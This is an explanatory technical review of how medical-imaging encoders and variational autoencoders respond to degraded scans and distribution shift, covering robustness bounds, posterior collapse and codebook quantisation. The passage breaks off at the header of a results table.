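# Robustness of learned image representations to degraded scans and distribution shift in medical imaging

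## Image encoders, degraded scans and distribution shift

A learned image representation is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from an image. In many diagnostic systems in medical imaging, an encoder turns the scan into a representation of fixed length, and a much smaller model predicts a diagnosis from it. Scans also vary for reasons unrelated to disease, such as patient movement, aging scanners and file compression. These variations change the representation, which may change the diagnosis. Researchers who study robustness measure how much the representation changes and try to determine how much accuracy is lost as a result.

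### From scan to diagnosis

A chest X-ray of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels consists of about a million brightness values. In the notation of *Representation Learning from OCT Images* by Tabia, Sidibé and colleagues (2026), a survey of retinal imaging, an encoder f turns a scan x into a representation z = f(x), and a predictor g then outputs the diagnosis, g(z). The representation is a list of numbers that is short compared with the scan. For example, the five brain MRI encoders compared in *Do 3D Medical Foundation Models See Through MRI Artifacts?* by Mielcarz, Klaaby and Mehdipour Ghazi (2026) produce representations of 512 to 2,048 numbers. If z contains information such as heart size or tumour volume, that information usually lies in combinations of entries rather than in a single entry.

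The function f includes preprocessing, the network and pooling. Preprocessing resizes the scan and rescales its brightness. A vision transformer, the network used in most of the encoders discussed here, then cuts the image into patches and computes a vector (a "token") for each patch, plus a "class token" for the whole image. Pooling reduces these to one vector, either by keeping the class token or by averaging the patch tokens. Preprocessing and pooling both affect how far z moves when the image degrades, so a measured sensitivity describes the whole pipeline.

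To find out what z contains, researchers train a probe, which is a small classifier that takes z as input. They freeze the encoder's weights, run labelled scans through it, and fit the probe to the resulting lists. The probe is usually linear, meaning it multiplies each entry of z by a weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability. *DINOv2 for PET* (2026), which compares encoders on PET scans, explains that with frozen encoders and light classifiers, any difference in score reflects the data used to train the encoder, not the capacity of the model.

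In *Exploring scalable medical image encoders beyond text supervision*, Pérez-García, Sharma and colleagues (2024) probed seven encoders on chest X-rays in this way. The encoders scored similarly for pneumonia, with AUROC (defined below) between 0.837 and 0.890. For chest tubes, in another dataset, the area under the precision-recall curve, a score that drops when false alarms mix with true findings, ranged from 25% to 91%. The highest score came from RAD-DINO, which the team had trained themselves. But a representation that records tubes well can also give a probe for collapsed lung a shortcut, because doctors insert these tubes to treat the condition. Muthyala, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography*, cite earlier work in which models relied on this confounder to classify collapsed lungs.

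A low probe score is harder to interpret than a high one, because the detail may be missing from z or may be encoded in a form that no weighted sum can recover.

AUROC and calibration error describe how well a diagnostic model performs. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score leaves it unchanged. Calibration error measures how far the model's confidence is from its actual accuracy. To compute it, one sorts predictions into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. If a model assigns 90% confidence to each of 100 scans and is right on 75, that group's gap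 is 15 percentage points. A model is reliable under shift when it stays both accurate and well calibrated on images from a distribution other than the one its developers used.

### The variational autoencoder

An autoencoder consists of an encoder network, which compresses an image into a code, and a decoder network, which rebuilds the image from the code. Training adjusts both until the rebuilt image resembles the original. Autoencoders are convenient for studying degradation because researchers can decode a code to see what it retained. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE), whose encoder outputs a probability distribution over codes instead of a single code.

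For each image x, the encoder produces J means, μ₁ to μ_J, and J standard deviations, σ₁ to σ_J. Each pair describes a bell curve for one entry of the code. During training the software draws a code from these curves:

```
z_j = μ_j + σ_j · ε_j
```

Here ε_j is a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Because all the randomness comes from ε_j, the training algorithm can calculate how a small change in μ_j or σ_j would alter the result and adjust the encoder to match. The decoder takes z and outputs a probability distribution over images, p(x|z). In the Gaussian case, this distribution gives each pixel a predicted brightness with some spread around it. After training, users commonly skip the random draw and use the means as the representation.

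Training maximises this quantity, averaged over the images:

```
L(x) = E[ log p(x|z) ] − β · KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )
```

The symbol q(z|x) stands for the encoder's distribution over codes for image x, and E for an average over codes drawn from it. The first term is the reconstruction term: it is high when the decoder assigns high probability to the original image. In the second term, p(z) is a fixed reference distribution, the standard normal in every entry. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions coincide and grows as they separate. The weight β sets the balance between the terms. Kingma and Welling's original has β = 1, and *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) describes the version with an adjustable weight, usually above 1. For bell curves the divergence has an exact formula:

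```
KL = ½ · Σ_j ( μ_j² + σ_j² − 1 − log σ_j² )
```

The penalty is zero for an entry whose mean is 0 and standard deviation is 1 for every image, but the entry carries no information because it is drawn from the same distribution whatever the scan. An entry with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.1 encodes a value precisely and adds a penalty of about 3.8. At β = 4 that penalty rises to about 15, and training will keep the entry precise only if doing so improves the reconstruction term by more than that.

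*Disentangling by Factorising* (2018) shows that the average KL term splits exactly into two parts: the information the code carries about the image, and the distance between the overall distribution of codes and the reference distribution. Raising β, the weight on the KL term, penalises both parts more heavily, so the code stores less about each image and reconstructions get worse. A small, faint lesion covers few pixels and adds little to the reconstruction term, so it is likely to be lost early.

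In *MedVAE*, Varma, Kumar and colleagues (2025) trained six autoencoders on 1,052,730 medical images, using an objective with extra terms that reward perceptual similarity. The latent code is a smaller grid rather than a short list of numbers. One model, for example, reduces a 1,024 by 1,024 X-ray to a 128 by 128 grid. They then trained full image classifiers, not linear probes, on the codes. With the image area cut 16-fold and a single channel, average AUROC over five tasks was 0.695, compared with 0.692 for classifiers trained on the original images. With the area cut 64-fold, it fell to 0.634. On wrist fractures, however, AUROC was 0.737 with the original images and 0.703 with the 16-fold codes, so some diagnostic detail was lost even at the milder setting.

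### Encoders without a decoder

A VAE's code has to contain the information its decoder needs to reconstruct the image. Most pretrained encoders, also known as foundation models, are trained to give certain inputs similar representations, without reconstructing anything. Families of these encoders differ mainly in how they choose which inputs should have similar representations.

In self-distillation, two networks of the same design, a "student" and a "teacher", receive different augmented views of one image, made by random cropping and random changes of appearance. *Generalization of Self-Supervised Vision Transformers for Protein Localization Across Microscopy Domains* (2026) describes the procedure for DINO, the best-known method of this kind. Training uses no labels and changes the student's weights so that its output matches the teacher's, while the teacher's weights are a moving average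 of the student's. The teacher receives only large crops but the student also receives small ones, so the student's output for a small part of the image has to match the teacher's output for most of it. DINO's successor, DINOv2, adds a task in which the network fills in masked patches. Pérez-García and colleagues used DINOv2 to train RAD-DINO on 838,000 chest images without any reports.

Contrastive learning also starts from two views of one image, but it explicitly trains the encoder to place views of the same scan close together and views of different scans far apart. Two of the five encoders that Mielcarz and colleagues compared, BrainIAC and Neuro-SimCLR, were trained this way on tens of thousands of brain scans.

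Image-text matching uses the radiologist's report in place of a second view of the scan. One network encodes the scan, another encodes the report, and training brings each scan's representation close to that of its own report. *Rethinking Contrastive Targets in Radiology Language-Image Pretraining* (2026) describes such a set-up with 25,528 CT scans and two networks that each output 512 numbers. Pérez-García and colleagues object that a report mentions only part of what a scan shows. Radiologists often describe a healthy chest with a stock phrase such as "No cardiopulmonary process", and matching thousands of different chests to the same phrase may erase the anatomical differences between them. In support, they found that RAD-DINO's representations predicted patients' sex and age, which reports rarely state, better than those of encoders trained with text.

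Joint-embedding predictive architectures are a more recent family of methods that train a network to predict the representation of a hidden part of an image from the visible part. *RadJEPA* (2026) applies this approach to chest X-rays and compares it with self-distillation and image-text training.

These objectives affect how an encoder responds to a degraded scan. The original recipes for DINO and for SimCLR, the method behind the two contrastive brain encoders, both blur some of the views at random, so training rewards a representation that changes little under blur. Neither recipe includes MRI-specific faults such as a spike in the raw data. A plain VAE is not trained to keep its representation stable under any degradation, and its code has to record blur to reconstruct a blurred scan accurately. An encoder's stability under one degradation therefore depends partly on its training augmentations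 and may not carry over to another degradation.

### What degradation does to an image

Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. In Gaussian blur the weights follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, in pixels. The effect is easiest to state for stripes of light and dark. Stripes that repeat f times per pixel keep their position and lose contrast, and the fraction of their amplitude that survives is

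```
exp( −2 · π² · s² · f² )
```

With a blur of one pixel (s = 1), stripes that repeat every four pixels (0.25 cycles per pixel) keep about 29% of their amplitude, because the exponent is −2 × 9.87 × 1 × 0.0625, or about −1.23. Broad structures that repeat every 20 pixels keep 95%, and the finest possible pattern, alternating from pixel to pixel, keeps less than 1%. Blur therefore preserves the outline of the heart but removes the texture of early lung scarring. Mielcarz and colleagues used blurs of 0.6 to 1.4 voxels (the 3D equivalent of pixels), which leave between 64% and 9% of the amplitude at 0.25 cycles per voxel. Blur from a moving patient also has a direction. Muthyala and colleagues simulate breathing with a smear from head to foot and the heartbeat with a sideways one.

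Noise adds a random amount to each pixel. The simplest model draws that amount independently for every pixel from a normal (Gaussian) distribution. MRI needs a different model because the scanner records complex numbers, with a real and an imaginary part. Thermal noise is Gaussian in each part, but the image doctors see shows the magnitude, which cannot be negative. The resulting noise is called Rician. *MRI at low field* notes that it is close to Gaussian when the signal is strong and becomes lopsided when the signal is less than about twice the noise. *Rician Likelihood Loss for Quantitative MRI With Self‐Supervised Deep Learning* shows that the average reading always exceeds the true signal. The excess grows as the signal weakens. By that paper's formula, a true signal of zero reads on average as 1.25 times the noise level, and a signal of twice the noise level reads about 14% too high.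 Rician noise therefore turns black background grey and reduces the contrast between dark tissues, whereas Gaussian noise of the same strength would not.

*First Gradually, Then Suddenly*, a paper on object detection in compressed images, describes how JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rewrites each block as 64 coefficients, ranging from its average brightness to its finest detail. Each coefficient is then rounded to a multiple of some step size, which permanently loses information. Fine detail gets the coarsest steps because human vision is less sensitive to it, as *A secure online image trading system for untrusted cloud environments* explains. At strong settings, most fine-detail coefficients become zero and the edges of the blocks start to show. According to *Impact of image compression on deep learning-based mammogram classification*, radiological societies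 recommend compression ratios anywhere from 3 to 50, and most earlier studies of acceptable compression considered only images that radiologists would view. A ratio that is acceptable for radiologists may therefore still harm an encoder's performance.

The remaining degradations are peculiar to MRI. The scanner does not photograph the body. It measures the strengths of the waves that make up the image, a data set known as k-space, and a computer reconstructs the picture from them. Each k-space value contributes a wave across the entire image, so a local fault in the data becomes a global fault in the picture. Mielcarz and colleagues simulate three such artefacts:

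- A spike, from radio interference or unstable hardware, is one value that is far too large. It lays stripes or a herringbone pattern over the whole scan.
- Ghosting comes from measurements that are inconsistent at regular intervals, as when the patient breathes. The simulation weakens every third line of k-space. Halving those lines produces two faint copies of the image, each with a sixth of the original amplitude and displaced by a third of the image's width.
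- Gibbs ringing appears when the scan stops short of the outermost k-space values. Ripples form beside sharp edges, and fine detail disappears along with the missing values.

### Kinds of distribution shift

A new hospital can differ from the hospitals that supplied the training data in more than image quality. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) sort these differences by which link each one changes between the patient's true anatomy, the image of it, and the label the model has to predict.

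| Shift | What differs | Example | Can a synthetic degradation imitate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | The image, for the same anatomy | Scanner, resolution, protocol | In part |
| Population | The range of anatomy | Age, sex, genetics | No |
| Prevalence | The share of patients with the disease | A screening clinic instead of a specialist ward | No |
| Annotation (labelling practice) | The label, for the same image | Grading policy, annotators' experience | No |
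| Manifestation | The anatomy that goes with the disease | Patients who arrive at a later stage | No |

The last column reflects how synthetic degradations are made. The experimenter alters the pixels of an existing scan, while the patient, disease and label stay the same. This fits the definition of acquisition shift, a change in the image for fixed anatomy, but covers only part of it. *RadEdit* (2023), on stress-testing with edited images, counts patient positioning and film markings as part of acquisition shift, along with resolution and contrast, and neither blur nor noise reproduces a change in position. Degradation tests do come close to one practical case. Researchers often exclude noisy or faulty scans from their datasets, and Castro and colleagues treat such selection as akin to acquisition shift because the model will still receive those scans in the clinic.

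Measuring how z responds to blur gives no warning of prevalence shift, in which the disease becomes more or less common but image quality does not change. Suppose that half the scans in the development data show the disease and that the model is well calibrated there. A score of 50% then means that the image is equally consistent with disease and health. In a clinic where one patient in ten has the disease, the same image should score 10%, but the model still outputs 50%. If sick and healthy scans look as they did before, AUROC stays the same, but the model is badly calibrated. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) argues that models need recalibration after such a shift.

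Changes in labelling practice also can't be seen in the image. If one hospital's radiologists call a shadow pneumonia and another's do not, the same z has two correct labels. Population shift is milder in principle. Castro and colleagues point out that where the label derives from the image, as with a tumour outline that a radiologist draws by hand, a good predictor remains valid in a new population as long as the training data covered the range of anatomy found there. Moves between hospitals tend to combine several shifts. Castro and colleagues give the example of a model developed on high-resolution 3-tesla MRI scans of mostly older brain-tumour patients and then used on ordinary 1.5-tesla scanners.

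### Can sensitivity stand in for reliability?

Measuring reliability under shift directly requires labelled scans from the new hospital, but scans in clinical use arrive without confirmed diagnoses. Representation sensitivity is much easier to measure. One makes a degraded copy d(x) of a scan x and computes the distance between f(x) and f(d(x)), where f is the encoder, preferably as a fraction of the usual distance between two patients so that encoders with different scales can be compared. Researchers also use measures over whole sets of scans, such as centred kernel alignment and effective rank, and for some autoencoders they can prove limits on how far the code moves. None of these methods requires labels, so a hospital could use them to choose between encoders before a radiologist had labelled any local scans, but only if encoders with low sensitivity also turn out to be reliable.

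A representation may be stable because it contains little information. An encoder that gives the same output for every scan is unaffected by degradation, but any probe on it has an AUROC of 0.5. Real encoders show a milder version of this. Muthyala and colleagues altered tiny regions of chest X-rays and trained probes to tell altered images from clean ones. Using the class tokens of five pretrained transformers, these probes scored between 0.500 and 0.524, close to chance, while probes for diseases that change the whole chest scored between 0.642 and 0.913. By the usual measure these encoders are robust to small disturbances, but the same insensitivity could make them miss a small nodule.

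Stability can come from preprocessing. *Medical Foundation Model Features as Perceptual Loss for Brain MRI Contrast Dose* (2026) compared frozen encoders on knee, breast and thyroid images. RadImageNet, an encoder trained on radiology images, gave the best probe results, but the features from BrainIAC and SegVol changed least when the brightness changed. The paper attributes their stability largely to a normalisation step that cancels overall brightness changes before the image reaches the network, and does not treat it as evidence of good medical features.

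Synthetic degradations may also not resemble the real differences between hospitals' scans, even when the hospitals differ only in how they acquire images. Mielcarz and colleagues chose their severity levels by looking at the results, and warn that the levels are not clinical quality grades. They apply one artefact at a time, and their ghosting doesn't model the patient's actual motion. The choice of degradation can also affect which encoder looks robust. BrainIAC was the most sensitive of the five encoders in their MRI experiments, although it was among the steadiest under brightness changes.

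## Theory: how far a perturbed image can move an autoencoder's code

For a variational autoencoder (VAE), one can calculate how far a small change to the image moves the code. The distance depends on how steeply the encoder's means respond to the pixels and how widely the encoder spreads its codes around those means. The same calculation shows how training can make a code steadier by making it less informative.

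### Measuring movement

Let x be a clean scan and x′ a degraded copy, and write μ(x) for the list of means that the encoder outputs. The simplest measure of movement is the straight-line distance between the two lists:

```
raw distance = ‖ μ(x′) − μ(x) ‖
```

To compare encoders with different scales, one divides the code's displacement by the typical distance between patients, for example the root-mean-square distance between the codes of two randomly chosen patients. A value of 0.1 then means that the degradation moved the code by a tenth of that distance.

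Because a VAE's encoder outputs a bell curve for each entry, one can also compare the curves for the clean and degraded scans by their KL divergence:

```
KL = ½ · Σ_j [ (μ′_j − μ_j)² / σ_j²  +  σ′_j² / σ_j²  −  1  −  log( σ′_j² / σ_j² ) ]
```

If the standard deviations σ_j stay the same, only the first term remains, and the divergence is half the squared movement, measured in the encoder's standard deviations. *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* (Barrett, Camuto and colleagues, 2022) describes attacks that use this divergence to search for a tiny change to one image that brings its code distribution as close as possible to that of a different image.

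Changes of equal size to an autoencoder's code can degrade the decoded image by very different amounts. In *Latent Space Is Not Flat*, Xue, Chen and colleagues (2026) altered each code of a set of brain MRI scans by a tenth of its length and decoded the results. They separated each code into a "structure" part, made of the dominant spatial patterns in each small window, and a residual. In an autoencoder called MAISI, adding random noise to the structure gave a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 35.4 decibels against the unaltered decoding, while weakening the structure gave 24.6, which corresponds to about twelve times the mean squared error. The range was narrower in a vector-quantised autoencoder, from 29.5 to 33.6 decibels. The team used only ten volumes from five people and measured image quality, not diagnosis, but the result is enough to rule out using raw code distance as a measure of harm.

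### r-robustness

A VAE's reconstruction changes at least slightly whenever its input does, and it also varies between random draws for the same input. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*, therefore defined robustness as a matter of probability. Let δ be a perturbation, meaning a change added to the pixels of x, and let z′ be a code drawn for x + δ. The VAE is r-robust to δ if the new reconstruction is more likely than not to fall within distance r of the original one:

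```
P( ‖ dec(z′) − dec(μ(x)) ‖ ≤ r ) > 0.5
```

Here dec is the decoder, and the original reconstruction is decoded from the means. The margin R(x) is the size below which every perturbation satisfies this condition. Camuto and colleagues derive a lower bound on R(x) as follows.

1. Take the clean scan and let p be the probability that a randomly drawn code decodes to within r of the original reconstruction. Suppose that p is above 0.5.
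2. Assume the worst decoder compatible with that p. A flat boundary separates the codes that decode well from those that decode badly, and it lies across the direction in which the encoder's spread is smallest, σ_min. For a share p of the bell curve to lie on the good side, the centre of the curve must be Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from the boundary. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, and gives 0 for p = 0.5 and 1.28 for p = 0.9.
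3. Push the centre towards the boundary. After a shift of σ_min · Φ⁻¹(p) it sits on the boundary, half the draws decode badly, and r-robustness fails.
4. Convert the shift into pixels. The Jacobian J(x) is the table of slopes of every mean with respect to every pixel. A small perturbation moves the means by J(x)δ, and the length of that movement is at most ‖J(x)‖_F · ‖δ‖, where ‖J(x)‖_F is the square root of the sum of all the squared slopes.

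Together these steps give

```
R(x) ≥ σ_min · Φ⁻¹(p) / ‖J(x)‖_F
```

plus terms that vanish for small perturbations. If σ_min is 0.5, p is 0.9 and ‖J(x)‖_F is 2, the margin is at least 0.32.

A wider spread raises the bound because a given shift is smaller relative to the width of the curve. But it also scatters the reconstructions, which lowers p. Once p drops below 0.5, the VAE is not r-robust even on a clean image. Camuto and colleagues saw both effects when they varied β, the weight on the KL term in training. As β rose from 0.1 to 10, the encoder's spread grew, its slopes shrank and the margins increased. At excessive values of β, the reconstructions became too poor for any margin to exist.

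The team tested the bound on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), pictures of clothing and small colour photographs by searching for the perturbations that damaged reconstructions most. The measured margins rose almost linearly with the bound. The derivation ignores the perturbation's effect on the encoder's standard deviations, but in the team's attacks most of the damage came from changes to the means. It also treats the encoder as linear. For networks with ReLU activations, which are piecewise linear, this is exact only until the perturbation crosses into the next piece.

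The choice of r is a bigger problem for diagnosis. The value r is a distance summed over the whole image. A lesion of 10 by 10 pixels that is 0.2 brighter than its surroundings, on a scale from 0 to 1, contributes a distance of only 2. With r = 4, a value the team used in its digit experiments, a VAE could delete that lesion from the reconstruction and still count as robust.

### How encoder variance flattens the decoder

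The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. If an encoder's means have a Lipschitz constant of 5, a perturbation of length 0.1 in any direction moves them by at most 0.5. Camuto and Willetts (2022), in *Variational Autoencoders*, showed that the encoder's variance affects the decoder's Lipschitz constant through training.

During training the decoder receives codes that jitter with standard deviation σ. A steep decoder turns that jitter into widely varying reconstructions, which increases the average error, so training with a larger σ favours a flatter decoder. For one code entry and one output pixel, the variance of the output satisfies

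```
Var( dec(z) ) ≤ L² · σ²
```

where L is the decoder's Lipschitz constant. Rearranged, L is at least the standard deviation of the output divided by σ. This puts a floor under L, and certifying robustness would need a ceiling, a limitation that Camuto and Willetts acknowledge.

Their measurements go in the expected direction. For a VAE trained on a simple one-dimensional curve, the decoder's estimated constant fell from 5.2 to 2.2 when they raised σ from 0.5 to 1. For face photographs it fell from about 120,000 to 75,000, which is still far too large for a useful guarantee. Raising σ also removed medium and fine detail from the reconstructed faces, which began to look alike.

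A diagnostic probe reads the code without using the decoder, so the encoder's constant matters more here. The encoder's variance affects it only indirectly. To lower the encoder's constant, Camuto and Willetts added noise to the training images. On small colour photographs scaled from −1 to 1, noise with standard deviation 1 reduced the constant of the encoder's means from about 850 to 470.

### VAEs with limits fixed in advance

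Barrett and colleagues choose a VAE's Lipschitz constants before training and build them into the networks, whereas the work described so far trains a VAE and then finds out how robust it is. They repeatedly adjust each layer's weight matrix so that it cannot stretch distances, and use an activation function that sorts its inputs, which cannot stretch distances either. They then multiply each layer's output by a fixed factor. In a three-layer network with a target of 5, this factor is the cube root of 5, about 1.71, so the network can stretch distances by at most a factor of 5. The resulting limit on how far the code can move holds for every image and every perturbation, and does not rely on a straight-line approximation.

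With a decoder constant a, an encoder constant b and a fixed list of standard deviations σ, Barrett and colleagues prove that perturbations smaller than the following margin leave the reconstruction within r with probability above ε:

```
R ≥ √( (1 − ε) · (r/a)² − 4 · ‖σ‖² ) / b
```

They also prove a second bound and use the larger of the two. For r = 8, ε = 0.5, ‖σ‖ = 0.1 and both constants equal to 5, all within the range of their experiments, the guaranteed margin is 0.22. Spread over the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, that is a typical change of 0.008 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. The reconstruction may change by about 0.29 per pixel and still satisfy the criterion.

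A larger encoder variance reduces the margin in this formula but can increase it in the bound of Camuto and colleagues. The two results are compatible because Barrett and colleagues fix the decoder's steepness in advance, so extra noise cannot make the decoder flatter and only scatters the reconstructions. In their experiments, the choice of Lipschitz constant mattered much more than the size of σ.

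The certified networks were small, with codes of ten numbers, and the test images were digits and clothing. Constants between about 5 and 10 were useful, because reconstructions were too poor below that range and the VAEs were about as robust as ordinary ones above it. Within the range, more robust models reconstructed images less well. The guaranteed margins were often much smaller than those the team found by attacking the models. These VAEs also scattered their codes much more widely than standard ones, which is another reason to avoid comparing raw distances between encoders.

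*Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) is closer to the diagnostic setting because it certifies a classifier's decision rather than a reconstruction. It models the codes of a pretrained encoder as a mixture of bell-shaped clusters and computes how far a code can move before the decision could change. Dividing that distance by the encoder's Lipschitz constant near the scan gives a safe perturbation size. The method therefore needs a reliable value for that constant, which takes a lot of computation to obtain. Camuto and Willetts restricted their estimates to small fully connected networks for that reason.

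### A worked example: stability and information

A VAE with one pixel, one code entry and a linear decoder is simple enough to solve by hand. Suppose that the decoder predicts a brightness of w · z from the code z, and that the pixel x varies around this prediction with noise variance v. Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, show that a linear VAE at its optimum reproduces the exact solution of a classical statistical model, probabilistic principal component analysis. With one pixel and an average brightness of zero, the encoder is

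```
mean = w · x / (w² + v)        variance = v / (w² + v)
```

When the decoder slope w is 2 and the noise variance is 1, the code has mean 0.4x and variance 0.2 (standard deviation 0.447). A perturbation of 0.5 moves the mean by 0.2, or 0.45 standard deviations. Raising the noise variance to 4 changes the mean to 0.25x and the variance to 0.5. The same perturbation then moves the mean by 0.125, or 0.18 standard deviations, and the KL divergence between the clean and perturbed codes falls from 0.10 to 0.016.

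The code also becomes less informative when the noise variance rises from 1 to 4. Before the encoder receives the scan, the code entry has variance 1, the variance of the reference distribution. The scan provides information about the entry equal to half the natural logarithm of the ratio of its variance before the scan to its variance after. At noise variance 1 this is ½ · log(1/0.2), or 0.80 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). At noise variance 4 it is ½ · log(1/0.5), or 0.35 nats.

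These figures assume that the scans themselves are noisier in the second case, with a total variance of 8 instead of 5. If a developer sets the noise variance to 4 but the scans still have a total variance of 5, the best decoder slope after retraining is √(5 − 4) = 1.

| Decoder slope | Noise variance | Total scan variance | Movement for a perturbation of 0.5, in encoder standard deviations | Same movement, as a fraction of the distance between patients | Information, in nats |
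|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.11 |

The top and bottom rows describe the same scans. Retraining changed the mean from 0.4x to 0.2x, which halved both the effect of the perturbation and the gap between patients. Relative to that gap, the perturbation therefore moves the code exactly as far as before, although it moves the code only a quarter as far in encoder standard deviations. A probe that reads the means could compensate by doubling its weight, so in this one-pixel case only a user who samples codes at random loses information.

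When an image has several features, the means can lose information as well. Suppose scans vary independently in heart size, with variance 5, and in a fine lung texture, with variance 0.5. For each feature, the square of the best decoder slope is the feature's variance minus the noise variance. With noise variance 1, the result for texture would be negative, so the best slope is zero and the encoder's output does not depend on texture. If blur then removes the texture, the code does not move by any of the three measures and so looks perfectly stable, but no probe can recover the texture from it, even on clean scans.

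### Posterior collapse

A code entry has undergone posterior collapse when the encoder outputs the reference distribution for that entry on every scan, so the entry carries no information about the image. In their experiments, Lucas and colleagues counted an entry as collapsed if its KL divergence from the reference distribution was below 0.01 for at least 99% of images.

Using this definition, they measured collapse in VAEs with 200 code entries, trained on MNIST with the noise variance fixed at different levels. No entries collapsed at a variance of 0.01, but about 3% did at 0.1, about 27% at 1 and about 90% at 10. The pattern was less regular for face photographs, where 33% of entries collapsed at 0.1 but only 3% at 1. Lucas and colleagues proved that collapse in linear VAEs comes from the statistical model itself, although researchers often blame the KL penalty alone. If the assumed noise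 is large enough, the model fits the data best by treating real variation as noise.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, extended the analysis to nonlinear networks and derived a condition for the collapse of the entire code:

```
β · v > largest variance of the data along any direction
```

In the one-pixel example, where the scans have variance 5 and β is 1, the code collapses once the noise variance v exceeds 5. The code's movement and information both shrink as v approaches 5 and are zero beyond it. The condition also shows that β and the noise variance have the same effect on the encoder, so raising β from 1 to 4 affects it as much as quadrupling the assumed noise variance would. Li and colleagues trained VAEs on synthetic data and on photographs and clothing pictures reduced to 8 by 8 pixels, and the codes collapsed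 close to the predicted thresholds. The proof covers only small departures from the collapsed state, so much of the evidence for realistic networks comes from these experiments.

A fully collapsed encoder gives every image the same code, so its raw distance and KL divergence are both zero, the best possible score. Dividing by the distance between patients at least exposes the failure, because that distance is also zero and the ratio is undefined.

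Partial losses of this kind occur in practice. *Generative Latent Representations of 3D Brain MRI for Multi-Task Downstream Analysis* (2026) attributes slightly smoothed cortical boundaries and deep brain structures in its reconstructions to compression and the KL penalty, though it does not separate the two causes. In the same study, shrinking the code from a 24×24×24 grid to 12×12×12 made reconstructions measurably worse, particularly for datasets not seen in training. *Taming Sampling Perturbations with Variance Expansion Loss for Latent Diffusion Models* (2026) likewise describes a stronger KL term as reducing sensitivity but blurring reconstructions. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025), however, trains the encoder on deliberately perturbed images and gains robustness without losing reconstruction quality.

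### Where the theory stops helping

The guarantees cover the worst perturbation of a given length, and the length of noise grows with the number of pixels. In a 1,024 by 1,024 X-ray, noise with a standard deviation of 1% of the brightness range has a length of about 10. An encoder with a Lipschitz constant of 5 could then move its code by up to 51. If the code has ten entries that follow the reference distribution, two random codes are only about 4.5 apart, so the guarantee doesn't rule out any realistic change in the code. But for a linear encoder with the same constant, random noise of this strength would typically move the code by no more than 0.16, because the effects of a million independent pixel changes largely cancel.

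Blur does not cancel in this way. It removes fine detail, so its effect on the code depends on how strongly the encoder responds to fine detail. Blurring away lung texture will move the code if the encoder relies on that texture, but will hardly move it if training has made the encoder insensitive to it. A bound that depends only on the length of the perturbation cannot distinguish these cases. Strong blur can also take the image well outside the region where the linear approximation behind the r-robustness margin holds.

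Degradation can also destroy information. JPEG compression rounds its coefficients, so two different scans may become the same file. Blur weakens fine patterns, which software could in principle amplify again if rounding had not already removed them. A one-pixel blur reduces the finest pattern from an amplitude of 20 grey levels to about 0.14, so the pattern disappears when the software stores the image in whole grey levels.

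Suppose that two patients' scans, x₁ and x₂, differ only by a faint nodule, and that compression turns both into the same image, y. Any encoder must give y a single code. By the triangle inequality,

```
‖ μ(x₁) − μ(x₂) ‖  ≤  ‖ μ(x₁) − μ(y) ‖ + ‖ μ(y) − μ(x₂) ‖
```

so at least one of the two codes has to move by half or more of the distance that separated the patients before compression. An encoder whose code hardly moves for either patient must have given them nearly the same code to begin with, when the nodule was still visible in the scan.

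## Degradation experiments on autoencoder codes

The theoretical limits on how far a code can move are too loose to predict the effect of ordinary noise or blur, but researchers can measure that effect directly. The more informative experiments also measure the effect on a later task, such as outlining an organ or diagnosing a disease.

### Snapping codes to a codebook

Rounding a code is one way to keep small disturbances out of it. *Vector Quantisation for Robust Segmentation* (Santhirasekaram, Kori and colleagues, 2022) does this in a U-Net, a standard network for segmentation, the task of marking which pixels belong to an organ. A U-Net compresses the scan into a grid of vectors at its narrowest point, the bottleneck, and then expands the grid into an outline. The paper's version, VQ-UNet, replaces each vector in the grid with the nearest one in a codebook of 1,024 vectors learned during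 training. VQ-UNet isn't strictly an autoencoder, because it outputs an outline instead of rebuilding the scan, but the codebook technique comes from one, the vector-quantised VAE.

When noise shifts a vector, the bottleneck's output stays the same unless a different codebook entry becomes the nearest, in which case the output jumps to that entry. Rounding similarly turns 3.1 and 3.3 both into 3, but 3.4 and 3.6 into 3 and 4. A vector that sits exactly on its entry can move by half the distance to the next entry before the output jumps. The team had hoped to use the average of these half-distances as a single tolerance for the whole codebook, which would require evenly spaced entries. But in all five of their codebooks, the standard deviation of the half-distances was larger than the average, so they gave each entry its own tolerance.

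In the noise experiment, the team corrupted abdominal CT scans, chest X-rays and prostate MRI scans with Gaussian noise, salt-and-pepper noise (which turns random pixels black or white) or Poisson noise (which depends on pixel brightness), at five levels from 0 to 30%. They drew 100 noise patterns per image at each level and measured how much the bottleneck features varied between draws. The average variance was between 0.43 and 0.56 in the ordinary U-Net and between 0.00005 and 0.0003 in VQ-UNet, at least 1,500 times smaller in every comparison. These raw variances don't account for the possibility that the two networks scale their features differently. Some codebook entries are also so close together that a jump between them adds almost nothing to the variance.

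The effect on the outlines was much smaller. The team scored them with the Dice coefficient, which measures the overlap between the predicted and true regions on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training data | Test data | U-Net | VQ-UNet |
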